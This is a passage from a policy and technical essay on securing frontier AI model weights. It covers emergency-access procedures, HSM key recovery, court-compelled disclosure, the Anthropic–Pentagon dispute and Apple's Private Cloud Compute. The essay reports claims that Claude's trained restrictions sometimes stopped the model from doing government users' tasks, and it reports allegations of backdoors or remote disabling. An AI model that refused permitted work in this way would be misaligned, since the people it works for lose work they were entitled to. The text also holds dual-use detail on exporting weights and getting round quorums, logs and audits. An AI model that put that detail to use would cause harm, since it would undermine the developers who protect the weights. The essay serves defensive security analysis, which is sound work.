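| A faulty update makes the key service refuse every machine | Restore the previous policy | No | The previous policy may have a known flaw |
| The key service won't restart | Start the approved version with smart cards | No | Small, if the HSM checks the software |
| A network fault locks staff out | Reset the routers from a panic room | No | Small, if the machines encrypt their traffic |
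| A disaster destroys every HSM | Have a quorum rebuild the wrapping key in a new HSM | Yes | The quorum could set up the new HSM to release the data keys |
| Engineers can't explain a fault with existing tools | Approve a new diagnostic program | Usually | The program could export the weights |

Engineers will not have a prepared tool for every emergency. When they don't have one, Barrett and colleagues suggest making the engineer work through a closely monitored intermediate machine. It can limit which servers the engineer reaches, require a colleague to approve each command and restrict how fast the engineer works. The engineer's own computer may also have no internet connection.

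A limit on output would be especially useful for weights because they are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying the 2 TB of 16-bit weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 23 days. The limit would not protect the 32-byte data key, so an emergency session must never be able to read it.

Staff who rarely use emergency access may fail when they need it, as Google's engineers did with the smart card, but frequent drills could make requests for access seem routine. A developer can avoid this by holding drills on a separate copy of the system that stores a model with random weights. Staff would use the same cards and commands, and anyone who asked for access to the real model would still stand out.

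Barrett and colleagues understandably don't include a waiting period, since they want to restore services quickly. For the two emergencies in the table that can usually wait, a developer could add a day's delay with little disruption and let outside reviewers block the request, as it could for new software. The HSM would have to notify the reviewers automatically and confirm that they had received the notice. If the developer's staff sent the notice instead, an employee could be ordered to withhold it.

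## Can a government compel a developer to use its own recovery procedures?

A US court can generally order a company to use a capability it already has, but its power to make the company build a new one is much less certain. A developer whose staff can rebuild a key or approve an export program would therefore struggle to argue that it can't produce its weights. No order for a frontier model's weights seems to be public, so the closest evidence comes from disputes over encryption keys and from Anthropic's 2026 conflict with the Pentagon.

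### The key-recovery dispute of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, the US government proposed a form of key escrow in which people could use strong encryption but government agencies would have access to copies of the keys. The best-known version was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip whose master keys would be available to law enforcement.

Businesses and private citizens protested. Some people looking for a compromise pointed out that companies had their own reason to keep spare keys, since losing a key could make important files unreadable. Under their proposal, described in Gladman's *Key recovery*, companies would commit to using key recovery and let the authorities benefit from it under legal safeguards. In return, governments would stop reading the data secretly and approach its owner instead, much as police do with a search warrant.

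Gladman, who had worked for the UK Ministry of Defence for 35 years, compared which groups needed key recovery for which data.

| Group | Traffic on a network link | Messages between users, such as email | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Businesses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private citizens | No | No | Yes |

Users of a network link don't need to recover a lost key, because the two ends can agree on a new one and send the data again. Stored data may have no other copy, and Gladman thought the benefits of backing up its keys would almost always outweigh the risks. Intelligence agencies mainly intercepted communications, so their interests were nearly the opposite. The groups' needs therefore overlapped less than supporters of the compromise had assumed.

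*The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues, 1998; first edition 1997) went further and argued that what governments wanted was almost completely incompatible with what businesses needed.

Their main example was secrecy, since governments wanted to recover keys without the owner's knowledge. Even a company that held its own keys would have had to keep its recovery staff separate enough from the data's owners that the owners couldn't tell when someone had released a key. Businesses rarely need this secrecy. Their rules on who may recover a key are usually well known, and they rely on audits to catch fraud and mistakes.

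Governments also wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day. A company might sensibly keep its backup key in a bank's safe-deposit box, but it couldn't have met that deadline. Meeting it would have required a network linking many law enforcement agencies with many key centres, which Abelson and colleagues thought would be extraordinarily difficult to secure. The network would also have been enormous, because governments wanted key recovery for nearly all encryption, including telephone calls.

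Abelson and colleagues accepted that a business might want to recover the keys to "irreproducible stored data". They also thought small recovery systems were fairly easy to build. By mid-1998, however, they knew of no design that met both the governments' demands and users' requirements for security and cost. The US government had meanwhile tied key recovery to its export rules for encryption products. Gladman called the result key escrow in disguise for private citizens abroad, who couldn't get strong protection from these products without key recovery.

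### How the arguments apply to model weights

Model weights are stored data, and replacing them can take months of computing. Even a repeated training run might not produce the same weights. Weights are therefore a clear example of the data for which Gladman and Abelson et al. both accepted a business need.

| | Governments in the 1990s | Businesses in the 1990s | A government that wants model weights |
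|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Access without the owner's knowledge | Open rules and audits | Possibly secret from the public and most staff |
| Coverage | Nearly all encryption | Mainly stored data that was hard to replace | One model from one developer |
| Speed | Within two hours | Whatever suited the business | Days or weeks may be acceptable |

Much of the case against key recovery in the 1990s rested on its scale, and that argument is weaker for model weights. A government that wants one model doesn't need a worldwide network or millions of people's keys. It may also be able to wait, since weights stay useful for months, although a government at war might be less patient.

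The other risks remain because a recovery key is an extra path to the data. Abelson and colleagues warned that insiders could abuse such a path for money or ideology, or under blackmail. A frontier developer's recovery key would also be an unusually attractive target, because one key could unlock every checkpoint of a model.

Gladman's table needs a correction for model weights. Intelligence agencies may have had little interest in stored data in the 1990s, but RAND's highest security level is meant to protect weights from them, among other attackers. Both the agencies and the business want this kind of stored data to be recoverable.

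Abelson and colleagues argued that nobody ever needs to recover a signature key, because the owner can revoke a lost key and issue another. That argument also needs a qualification when an HSM accepts new software only if one particular key has signed it. If the developer loses that key, someone must be able to make the HSM trust a replacement, and whoever can do that can also approve an export program.

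Secrecy remains the main difference between what a business needs and what a government may want. If a court orders a developer to produce its weights, at least some managers will know, whereas the owners of data would not have known under the 1990s proposals. But the court might forbid those managers from telling other staff, customers or the public. A government might also send its order to a cloud company that runs the developer's key management service, and the developer might then never find out.

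Disaster recovery can usually wait a day or more and doesn't have to be secret, so a developer could design its recovery procedure to require outside witnesses and an automatic notice to every employee. The procedure would still work after a fire, but it would be of little use for carrying out a secret order. A government willing to act openly could still order the developer to use it.

### The BitLocker warrant in Guam

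When a company stores recovery keys for its customers' convenience, investigators can obtain them with a warrant, as happened with BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. In early 2025, the FBI served Microsoft with a warrant for the keys to three laptops that investigators had seized but couldn't decrypt. They were investigating alleged fraud in Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. Microsoft had the keys in its cloud and handed them over. Thomas Brewster reported the case in Forbes, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes it as the first known case of Microsoft giving BitLocker keys to law enforcement.

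Microsoft says it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year. It provides the key if it has one and the order is valid, but HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* adds that Microsoft often can't help because the user never backed up a key with the company. The encryption is the same either way, so Microsoft's ability to comply depends on whether it has a copy of the key.

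This is close to what supporters of the 1990s compromise had in mind, except that they expected the authorities to approach the owner of the data. Microsoft was only storing other people's keys and had little stake in the laptops' contents. An AI developer would be handing over its own most valuable property, so it would have a much stronger reason to challenge the order in court. If it lost, it would be in the same position as Microsoft in Guam, holding a working key and facing a valid order.

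### Using an existing capability or building a new one

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets US courts issue orders they need to make their other decisions effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order under this act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two phones. The court thought the burden was small, partly because the company itself regularly recorded dialled numbers with the same kind of device, for purposes such as checking bills and detecting fraud. The government could make a similar argument against an AI developer that rehearses its key recovery every year.

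The US wiretap-assistance law of 1994, known as CALEA, makes the distinction explicit for encryption. Telecommunications carriers must be able to carry out authorised wiretaps. But under 47 U.S.C. 1002(b)(3), a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communication unless it provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". A carrier that never had the key doesn't have to obtain it. The act also doesn't authorise law enforcement to require a specific design of equipment or systems.

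CALEA applies to telecommunications carriers and covers communications, so it neither requires an AI developer to produce its weights nor excuses the developer from an order under another law. It is useful mainly as an example of Congress making a company's duty to decrypt depend on whether the company has the key.

Three later examples show how differently governments and courts can treat the question:

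- In 2013, a US court secretly ordered the email service Lavabit to hand over its encryption keys and fined it for delay, after which the owner complied and closed the service.
- In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help it guess an iPhone's passcode, but dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether Apple had to comply.
- In the UK, a technical capability notice can require a telecommunications operator to create and maintain the ability to remove encryption that it has applied.

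Applied to model weights, the distinction gives different answers for different designs.

| What the developer has | What staff would have to do | Existing or new capability? |
|---|---|---|
| A spare key in a safe | Open the safe and decrypt a checkpoint | Existing |
| A quorum of employees | Meet and rebuild the key | Existing |
| The power to approve software for its TEEs | Write an export program and approve it | The power exists, but the program doesn't |
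| An HSM with fixed rules | Break into the HSM | New, and perhaps impossible |
| A device that never outputs weights | Break into the device | New, and perhaps impossible |

The power to approve software is the hardest to classify, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The developer could argue that an order to write an export program is like the order to Apple. But the program might need only a few lines of code, and a developer that approves new training software every week would struggle to argue that one more approval is a heavy burden.

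Even if a device never output a model's weights, a government could order the developer to fine-tune away the model's safeguards inside the device and then run the altered model on the government's behalf. RAND's proposed device could both fine-tune and run a model, and the developer would already use both functions in its ordinary work.

If the order arrives during initial training, before the weights are inside the device, it would require only an existing capability.

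### Removing a path before and after an order

A company can generally choose not to have a capability. No general rule of US law requires a business to be able to decrypt its own data, and messaging companies have lawfully given up the ability to read their customers' messages. Abelson and colleagues considered it particularly important for a business to control when it destroys recoverable keys it no longer needs. An AI developer could therefore set up replicated HSMs, test them and destroy the spare key in the safe as part of ordinary security work.

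A developer would have to check its other obligations before removing a recovery procedure. It may have promised customers that it can restore their data, and some government rules also require this, although the US federal control SC-12(1) doesn't require a key that people can read. In the UK, a technical capability notice could oblige an operator to keep a capability before anyone has asked for particular data, but it is unclear whether an AI developer would count as an operator.

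Once a court has ordered the company to produce the weights, destroying the key would probably be contempt. It could also be a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1519, which sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation, even one they only expect. A court might well treat a stored key, or the checkpoint it unlocks, as a record.

The legal risk can therefore begin before the order arrives. If managers hear that the government is preparing an order and destroy the recovery key that night, prosecutors could use the timing and the managers' messages as evidence of intent. The company would have been much safer had it destroyed the key a year earlier to protect the model from thieves. It is best to remove an access path while designing the system, before anyone expects an order.

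Automatic deletion is a less clear case. If the developer's system deletes each recovery key after 90 days and an order arrives on day 80, staff who could stop the deletion would probably have to. If nobody could override the HSM, the key would be deleted despite the order. The developer would need good evidence that it chose this rule for ordinary reasons, and it would have accepted the risk of losing a key during a real disaster.

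Removal also has to include every copy of the recovery key. Old checkpoints that the key can decrypt may remain in several data centres, and as long as one copy of the key survives, the developer can't truthfully say that nobody can use it. Destroying every copy of the key solves this for old checkpoints as well as new ones.

### Which safeguards would prevent compliance?

Quorums, delays and logs protect well against a dishonest employee, but they may be weaker against a government order to the company, because the managers who normally enforce these safeguards may be trying to comply.

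| Safeguard | Would it prevent compliance? | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of employees | No | Individuals can refuse or resign |
| Employees abroad | Probably not | Foreign law may slow the process |
| Waiting period | No | The developer has time to go to court |
| Public log | No | Outsiders can see that someone approved a program |
| Independent holder in the same country | Only if the holder can lawfully refuse | The government may need a second order |
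| Independent holders abroad | Yes, unless they agree or their own governments compel them | Recovery depends on foreign organisations |
| Rules that nobody can change | Yes, if the hardware is secure | The developer can't fix mistakes in the rules |

*A quorum of employees* is unlikely to stop an order, since the company can instruct every holder at once and dismiss anyone who disobeys. In a 3-of-5 quorum, the recovery would fail only if at least three people refused to take part. If only one resigned, the other four could still rebuild the key, and the company could appoint a replacement.

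*Key holders abroad* offer little protection against a US order if they work for the developer. When US courts decide whether a company must produce something, they tend to consider whether the company controls it, rather than where it is. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies this principle to communications and cloud providers, which must produce customer data they control even if it is stored abroad. An employee in Zurich who holds part of a key still takes instructions from the company. Swiss law might forbid the employee to comply, but the developer would then have to persuade a US court to accept that as an excuse.

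An independent organisation in Zurich would be a stronger obstacle. The US government would normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help, which can take months, and they might refuse. But the Swiss authorities could also stop the organisation from helping in a real disaster. The developer could reduce this risk by dividing the outside half of the key among organisations in three countries, so that any two of them could rebuild it. No single country could then block a recovery, and a government that wanted the weights would need help from two. The protection would be weaker if the three governments were close allies.

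*A waiting period* helps only if a court suspends the order before the period ends. Otherwise, the developer has to comply.

*A public log* makes secrecy harder, because the developer can't approve an export program without leaving a public entry. But the developer may be able to disguise the entry as a routine update, and the government might order any inspectors who recognised the program to stay silent.

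It is unclear how a secrecy order would affect such a log. The developer could argue that the HSM published the entry automatically, under a rule set before the order. The government could reply that the developer knew this would happen when it approved the program. Some companies have tried a related approach, called a warrant canary, in which they regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders and stop publishing it if one arrives.

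### What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

At a meeting on Tuesday 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept the department's terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk.

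The department was asking for freer use of the model, not for a copy of the weights. An order under the Defense Production Act would have required Anthropic to provide the model as a service, which even a perfect no-access design would allow. Anthropic could easily have complied, because the two bans existed only in the contract and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

The case also produced unusually detailed evidence about a developer's access to copies of its model on other people's machines. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or its main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which cloud companies and the department test before use.

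A department memo had warned that Claude might contain backdoors and that Anthropic might disable it during military operations. The government backed away from this claim in court. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access, and on 27 August ruled the designation unlawful.

Anthropic has no access to these copies, but this isn't a no-access design, because the company still has its own copy of the weights. Supplying a model to a customer may create another access path, because the customer's administrators may be able to copy the weights if its machines don't keep them inside TEEs. A government that already runs the model on machines it controls might then not need to order the developer to do anything.

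The department had also designated Anthropic under a separate law with a broader definition, which covers the danger that anyone, not only an adversary, could interfere with a product's design or operation and so block or disrupt its use. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that the restrictions had sometimes stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

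Anthropic told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority didn't think Anthropic had bad motives, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

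The appeals court treated Anthropic's influence over future versions as a security risk even though the company couldn't access or change the version already in use. A no-access design wouldn't remove that influence, because a developer could still decide how to train its next model even if nobody could extract or alter the existing ones.

The evidence that this influence had caused harm was fairly thin. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which Claude refused some prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued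 at the appeal hearing in May that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

The majority left that judgement largely to the government. It wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on how a customer may use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

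The ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

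A 14-day delay built into an HSM would have outlasted Hegseth's deadline, which was three days after the meeting, but the courts took longer than 14 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the appeals court for an emergency suspension on 11 March and that the court refused on 8 April, 28 days later. The final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic first filed the case. A court might act faster to stop a company from handing over its weights, because a handover can't be undone, but a developer couldn't count on it.

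The government also pressured Anthropic without ordering it to produce anything. The company gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A developer that truthfully says it can't extract its weights may have a good defence against contempt of court, but it could still lose the government as a customer.

A no-access design might count for or against a developer under the broader law. The definition of a supply chain risk also includes the risk that someone may "extract data", which such a design would reduce. Attestation could show the department that nobody had changed the approved model. But officials might worry about depending on a model that its developer could not recover after a disaster.

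## What did existing systems without operator access give up?

Nobody has built a no-access design for a frontier model's weights, but several companies run large services that keep other secrets from their own staff. Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to run language models too large for its phones and computers, is the one most like a frontier developer's systems. Apple's engineers have to keep PCC working without being able to log in to its servers.

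PCC protects what users send to the model, such as an email to be summarised. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, before the phone sends anything, it checks each server's certificate and attestation report and looks for the fingerprint of the server's software in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it. Another company's relay hides the phone's internet address. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

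Like a key service that guards model weights, the phone releases a secret only to machines running approved software. The difference is that the user owns the phone, although Apple writes its software.

| Apple's choice | Recovery | Debugging | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers delete each request after answering it | There is no user data to restore | Engineers can't look back at the request that caused a fault | There is no user data to move |
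| Each restart creates a new storage key and discards the old one | Anything saved before the restart is lost | Files saved before a crash become unreadable | Old disks contain no readable user data |
| No remote shell or interactive debugger | Staff can't repair a live server by hand | Engineers have to reproduce the fault elsewhere | Little effect |
| Only pre-specified, audited logs and metrics leave a server | Staff can see that a server is failing | An unforeseen fault may need a new metric, and so new software | New hardware may need new metrics |
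| Apple signs all software and logs it publicly | Apple can reinstall from its own copy | A new diagnostic tool would appear in the log | Phones accept new software once it is in the log |

### Recovery without stored data

PCC doesn't need disaster recovery for user data because it keeps none. If a server loses power halfway through an answer, the phone still has the original email and can send it again. The server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, creates a new random key for the data disk at every restart and never saves it, so a restart makes any data that a bug left on the disk unreadable.

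Apple does have to restore the model and the software, but neither is secret from Apple, which can install its own copies on any replacement server. PCC protects model files against tampering the same way it protects the operating system. This lets a server detect an altered model but doesn't hide the model from Apple. PCC therefore wouldn't prevent Apple from complying with a government order for its weights.

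Apple's rules for PCC also exclude privileged access, even during a severe incident, and any way of adding such access to a running server by loading more software. Apple argues that even well-designed break-glass access is exceptionally hard to limit while someone is using it. For instance, an administrator who backs up a live server during an outage might accidentally copy users' data.

Staff who can't repair a server by hand can still restart it, replace it or install a new signed version of its software. This works because the servers are interchangeable and hold nothing of lasting value that Apple doesn't have elsewhere. A machine holding the only readable copy of a training run would be much harder to abandon.

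### Debugging without logging in

Apple left general-purpose logging and the usual debugging tools out of PCC. The few logs and metrics that may leave a server go through several layers of review. Apple has published the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs, so outsiders can check it for mistakes.

Deeper investigations can use a copy that contains no user data. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can change the software, attach a debugger and run demonstration models. This is a practical example of the small-model substitute for debugging access, and it can also miss faults that appear only at full size.

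*PCC*, a review the security firm Trail of Bits wrote within days of Apple's 2024 announcement, suggested that with these restrictions Apple had given up some monitoring, and potentially some reliability, in exchange for privacy. It also warned that the permitted metrics might not reveal distribution drift, in which users' requests gradually become less like the model's training data and its answers get worse. Metrics chosen for the engineers who keep servers running would show that a server was slow, but perhaps not that an answer was bad. Trail of Bits based its judgement on Apple's description and did not measure the running service.

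Much of this loss comes from hiding users' requests. A developer that hid only its weights could still log requests and answers, as far as its privacy rules allowed, and use the logs to detect drift.

Limits on outgoing data also protect weights better than they protect requests. If someone misused the metrics to send one kilobyte a second from each server, a short email would leak within seconds. A single server would need about 63 years to send the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model. As with emergency sessions, the limit would not protect the data key.

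### New servers and new software

PCC's servers go through an unusually thorough enrolment. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it against independent records while an outside observer monitors them. A server that passes receives a certificate for keys rooted in its Secure Enclave, and phones do not send data to any server without such a certificate.

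An AI developer could copy this procedure to enrol machines that will hold weights, but would need to give the outside observer more power. Apple describes its observer as monitoring the process, not as holding one of the keys needed to complete it.

Migration is also simpler for PCC than for weights, because no old secret has to reach the new server. Each server has its own key, which nobody can copy out of the Secure Enclave, and phones start encrypting requests to the new server's key. But a new machine that runs an existing model has to receive either an existing key or the weights themselves.

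A phone won't trust a new software version until the version's fingerprint is in the public log, and nobody can remove that entry without detection. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant updates become available if that is sooner.

A delay of up to 90 days is more acceptable for requests than for weights. If researchers discover after two months that a version of PCC was copying emails, Apple can stop further copying, but a program that copied a model's weights might finish on its first day.

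### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple began running part of PCC in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple built its latest models using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools on a user's behalf, now run on NVIDIA GPUs at Google.

| | PCC on Apple's hardware | PCC on Google Cloud |
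|---|---|---|
| Chips | Apple silicon | NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip |
| Protection for running software | Secure Enclave, checks at startup and signed code | TEEs on the processor and GPU, plus checks on the host computer's own software |
| Protection against tampered hardware | Images taken at the factory, sealed servers and certificates | A permanent ledger of all the machines, and at least two independent vendors' hardware behind the most sensitive attestations |
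| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and says that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host computers so that outsiders can inspect it. Ordinary TEEs treat the host as untrusted and leave its software out of the attestation report. Apple did not want to rely on TEEs alone, partly because a privileged program on the host might learn secrets through side channels, so it also applies its rules on transparency and privileged access to the host's software and firmware.

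Apple said PCC's five core requirements "remain exactly the same": servers keep no user data, technology enforces the guarantees, nobody has privileged access to running servers, attackers can't single out a user, and outsiders can verify all this. But it also said it would phase in the full protections on Google Cloud during a summer preview, so protection was temporarily weaker even though Apple made the same promise from the start. The announcement didn't specify which protections would come late.

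The extension is encouraging evidence on migration because Apple moved part of a service from its own chips to chips from three other companies without planning any new access for administrators. But Apple needed close cooperation from Google, Intel and NVIDIA, and it had no secret user data to carry across.

Using independent vendors would also help protect weights. If a key service required attestation from two vendors' hardware before accepting a machine, a leaked signing key at one vendor, or a government order to it, would not be enough to enrol a fake. The rule would not restrict whoever approves the software, though. Apple has kept that power for PCC on Google Cloud, since Apple devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved.

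At a conference in June, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, proposed four levels of security for cloud AI. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that level 0 relies mostly on company policy, while level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware and requires little trust in the cloud company. The levels rate how well a service protects its users' data, so a service could reach level 3 even if its developer kept an ordinary copy of the weights elsewhere.

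### What outside researchers found

Independent researchers have tested some of Apple's claims. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to the service. They confirmed that the devices use PCC's protocol, with some deviations, and that answers did not depend on earlier requests. The second finding is consistent with PCC keeping no user data, but a server could also store requests without letting them affect later answers.

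They also found limits to what outsiders can verify. Apple publishes the compiled software but only some of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the software from source to check that the two match. One security check in the published source code did not seem to be active in the live service. Source code could similarly mislead someone reviewing a program that handles weights, so the reviewer would also need to check the machines' settings.

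Trail of Bits raised the more basic objection that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Requiring hardware from several vendors partly addresses this on Google Cloud, but Apple still approves the software at both ends of the connection.

PCC has had security flaws too. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw that could expose data about users' requests. Apple could fix such a flaw because it can still sign new software.

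The evidence on whether PCC's restrictions make its answers worse is weak. Dittmar and colleagues suggested that the model might suffer because it doesn't learn from users' requests. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they measured scores slightly below Apple's published results. But the gap could equally come from differences in how they ran the test, and they had no version of the model trained on user data for comparison.

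### The cost of forgetting

A service that erases all context after each task can't continue a conversation the next day. Google's comparable system, Private AI Compute, has also worked this way. In September 2026, Google announced plans to add long-term memory (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). The company had found that workarounds, such as keeping a list of facts about the user, did not give an assistant enough context.

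Google plans to store each user's memory encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices. When the model needs the memory, the device will connect to a TEE, which will decrypt the data, answer the request, save any new context and encrypt everything again. Google will then have no key to lose or hand over, but a user who loses every device could lose the memory unless the key is backed up elsewhere.

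Apple's service is also changing. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new contents page for Apple's PCC security guide that lists a feature for longer conversations "with bounded cross-request state". This suggests that the servers now keep some data between requests for a limited time. Both companies started with the easiest case, in which no data needs to be kept, and have moved towards storage as they added features.

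### Two vaults for users' secrets

Apple and WhatsApp both run services that store secrets for years without letting their staff read them. Apple's iCloud Keychain keeps users' passwords and copies them between devices, and WhatsApp lets users make end-to-end encrypted backups of their messages. Both companies use groups of HSMs to help people who have lost their phones recover their data.

People can remember only short codes. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if the company could test 1,000 guesses a second, it would try them all in under 17 minutes. The HSMs prevent this by limiting the number of guesses. In iCloud Keychain, they destroy a user's recovery record after ten failed attempts. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, but the chance is higher if the user chose something predictable, such as a birthday.

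WhatsApp encrypts each backup with a random key, which the user can write down as 64 digits or protect with a password. With a password, an HSM vault stores the key and makes it permanently inaccessible after too many wrong attempts. The 64-digit version needs no vault but has the same weakness as a developer's spare key in a safe.

When one HSM fails, the others in its group can take over, which is why WhatsApp spreads its vault across several data centres. Even if a company lost every HSM, most users would lose nothing permanently, because their phones still hold the passwords or messages and could store a new record in a new vault. If one user in 1,000 had no working phone on the day of the disaster, 100,000 people in a service with 100 million users would lose their data.

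A user who forgets the code is in a similar position. If they still have a working phone, they can choose a new code and replace the old record. Otherwise, they may lose the data for good. The company's staff can't make an exception, however convincing the user's story is, because they have no override. This also means that a thief or a government has no override to exploit through customer support.

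Replacing the HSMs' software is harder. If administrators can install new firmware, they can install a version that allows unlimited guesses. An operator could prevent this by destroying the smart cards that authorise firmware changes, but then it could not fix a flaw in the old HSMs. It would have to build a second vault with corrected firmware and have users' phones store new records there. Users with working phones would move easily, but those who had lost their phones would need the old vault until they recovered their data, so the operator would have to keep running it despite the flaw.

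Even then, the company would still write the app or operating system that handles the secrets on the user's phone. A malicious update could bypass the HSMs and send the passwords or messages to the company, so destroying the cards closes only one access path.

### Which lessons apply to model weights

Trail of Bits pointed out that PCC's promise to retain nothing makes sense only for running a model. Training has to retain the weights, because they carry what the model has learned so far from one step to the next. A training system can therefore copy PCC's limits on logging and remote access, but not its approach to recovery.

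| | PCC | The two vaults | Weights during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system protects | Many short-lived requests | Many small, long-lived records | One very large model, including a series of checkpoints |
| Who has another copy | The user's device | Usually the user's device | Nobody, unless the developer arranges one |
| Cost of losing one secret | The user repeats a request | One user may lose passwords or messages | Possibly months of computing |
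| How often the secret changes | With every request | When the user changes the code or key | The weights at every step, but the wrapping key rarely |

The vaults can tolerate failures because each failure usually affects one person. If 1 per cent of users forgot their codes and had no working phone, the service would lose 1 per cent of its records and carry on. A developer with a 1 per cent risk of losing its only wrapping key would lose the same proportion on average, but losing that key would mean losing the entire model at once.

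An HSM can protect even very large weights because it needs to store only the wrapping key. Frequent checkpoints would add little work. On Meta's schedule of one every 33 minutes, the HSM would wrap about 44 new data keys a day. Approving frequent changes to the training software is a much bigger problem.

PCC's protection against targeted attacks does not carry over to model weights. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the system that assigns those servers has no information identifying the user. Someone who breaks into one server can therefore read only a small share of requests and can't choose whose. But every group of servers that runs the model holds a complete copy of the weights, so adding servers gives a thief more places to steal them from, even though it makes each user's request harder to find.

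The vaults also depend on keeping the code, which only the user knows, separate from the HSMs, which only the company controls. If a developer protected its own weights this way, its staff would both know the code and run the vault, so an order to the company would cover everything needed to decrypt the weights. To recreate the separation, the developer would have to give an outsider the user's role, for example by letting independent organisations hold part of the recovery key.

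The limit on guesses would need changing too. A user who loses a record after ten wrong codes can usually create another from a phone, but if ten wrong codes destroyed the only copy of a model's wrapping key, a disgruntled employee could destroy the model by typing ten random numbers. A developer would do better to use a long random key that nobody could guess in any number of attempts, so that the HSM would not have to erase anything after a mistake.

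Companies have begun to adapt these methods to weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestation reports from real chips, so it does not show that the approach works on the hardware a developer would use.

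## How much inconvenience would a no-access design impose on a frontier developer?

The inconvenience depends mainly on how often people need to run new software on the weights. A developer that only serves a finished model to customers can run the same program for weeks. A training team may change its program every day, and a researcher studying how the model works may write several new programs in an afternoon. Nobody has yet run a frontier model under a no-access design, so any estimate has to rely on draft security rules, speed tests of protected chips and some guesswork.

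### The strictest published rules

The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most detailed public account of strict restrictions. They want developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. They assume attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion.

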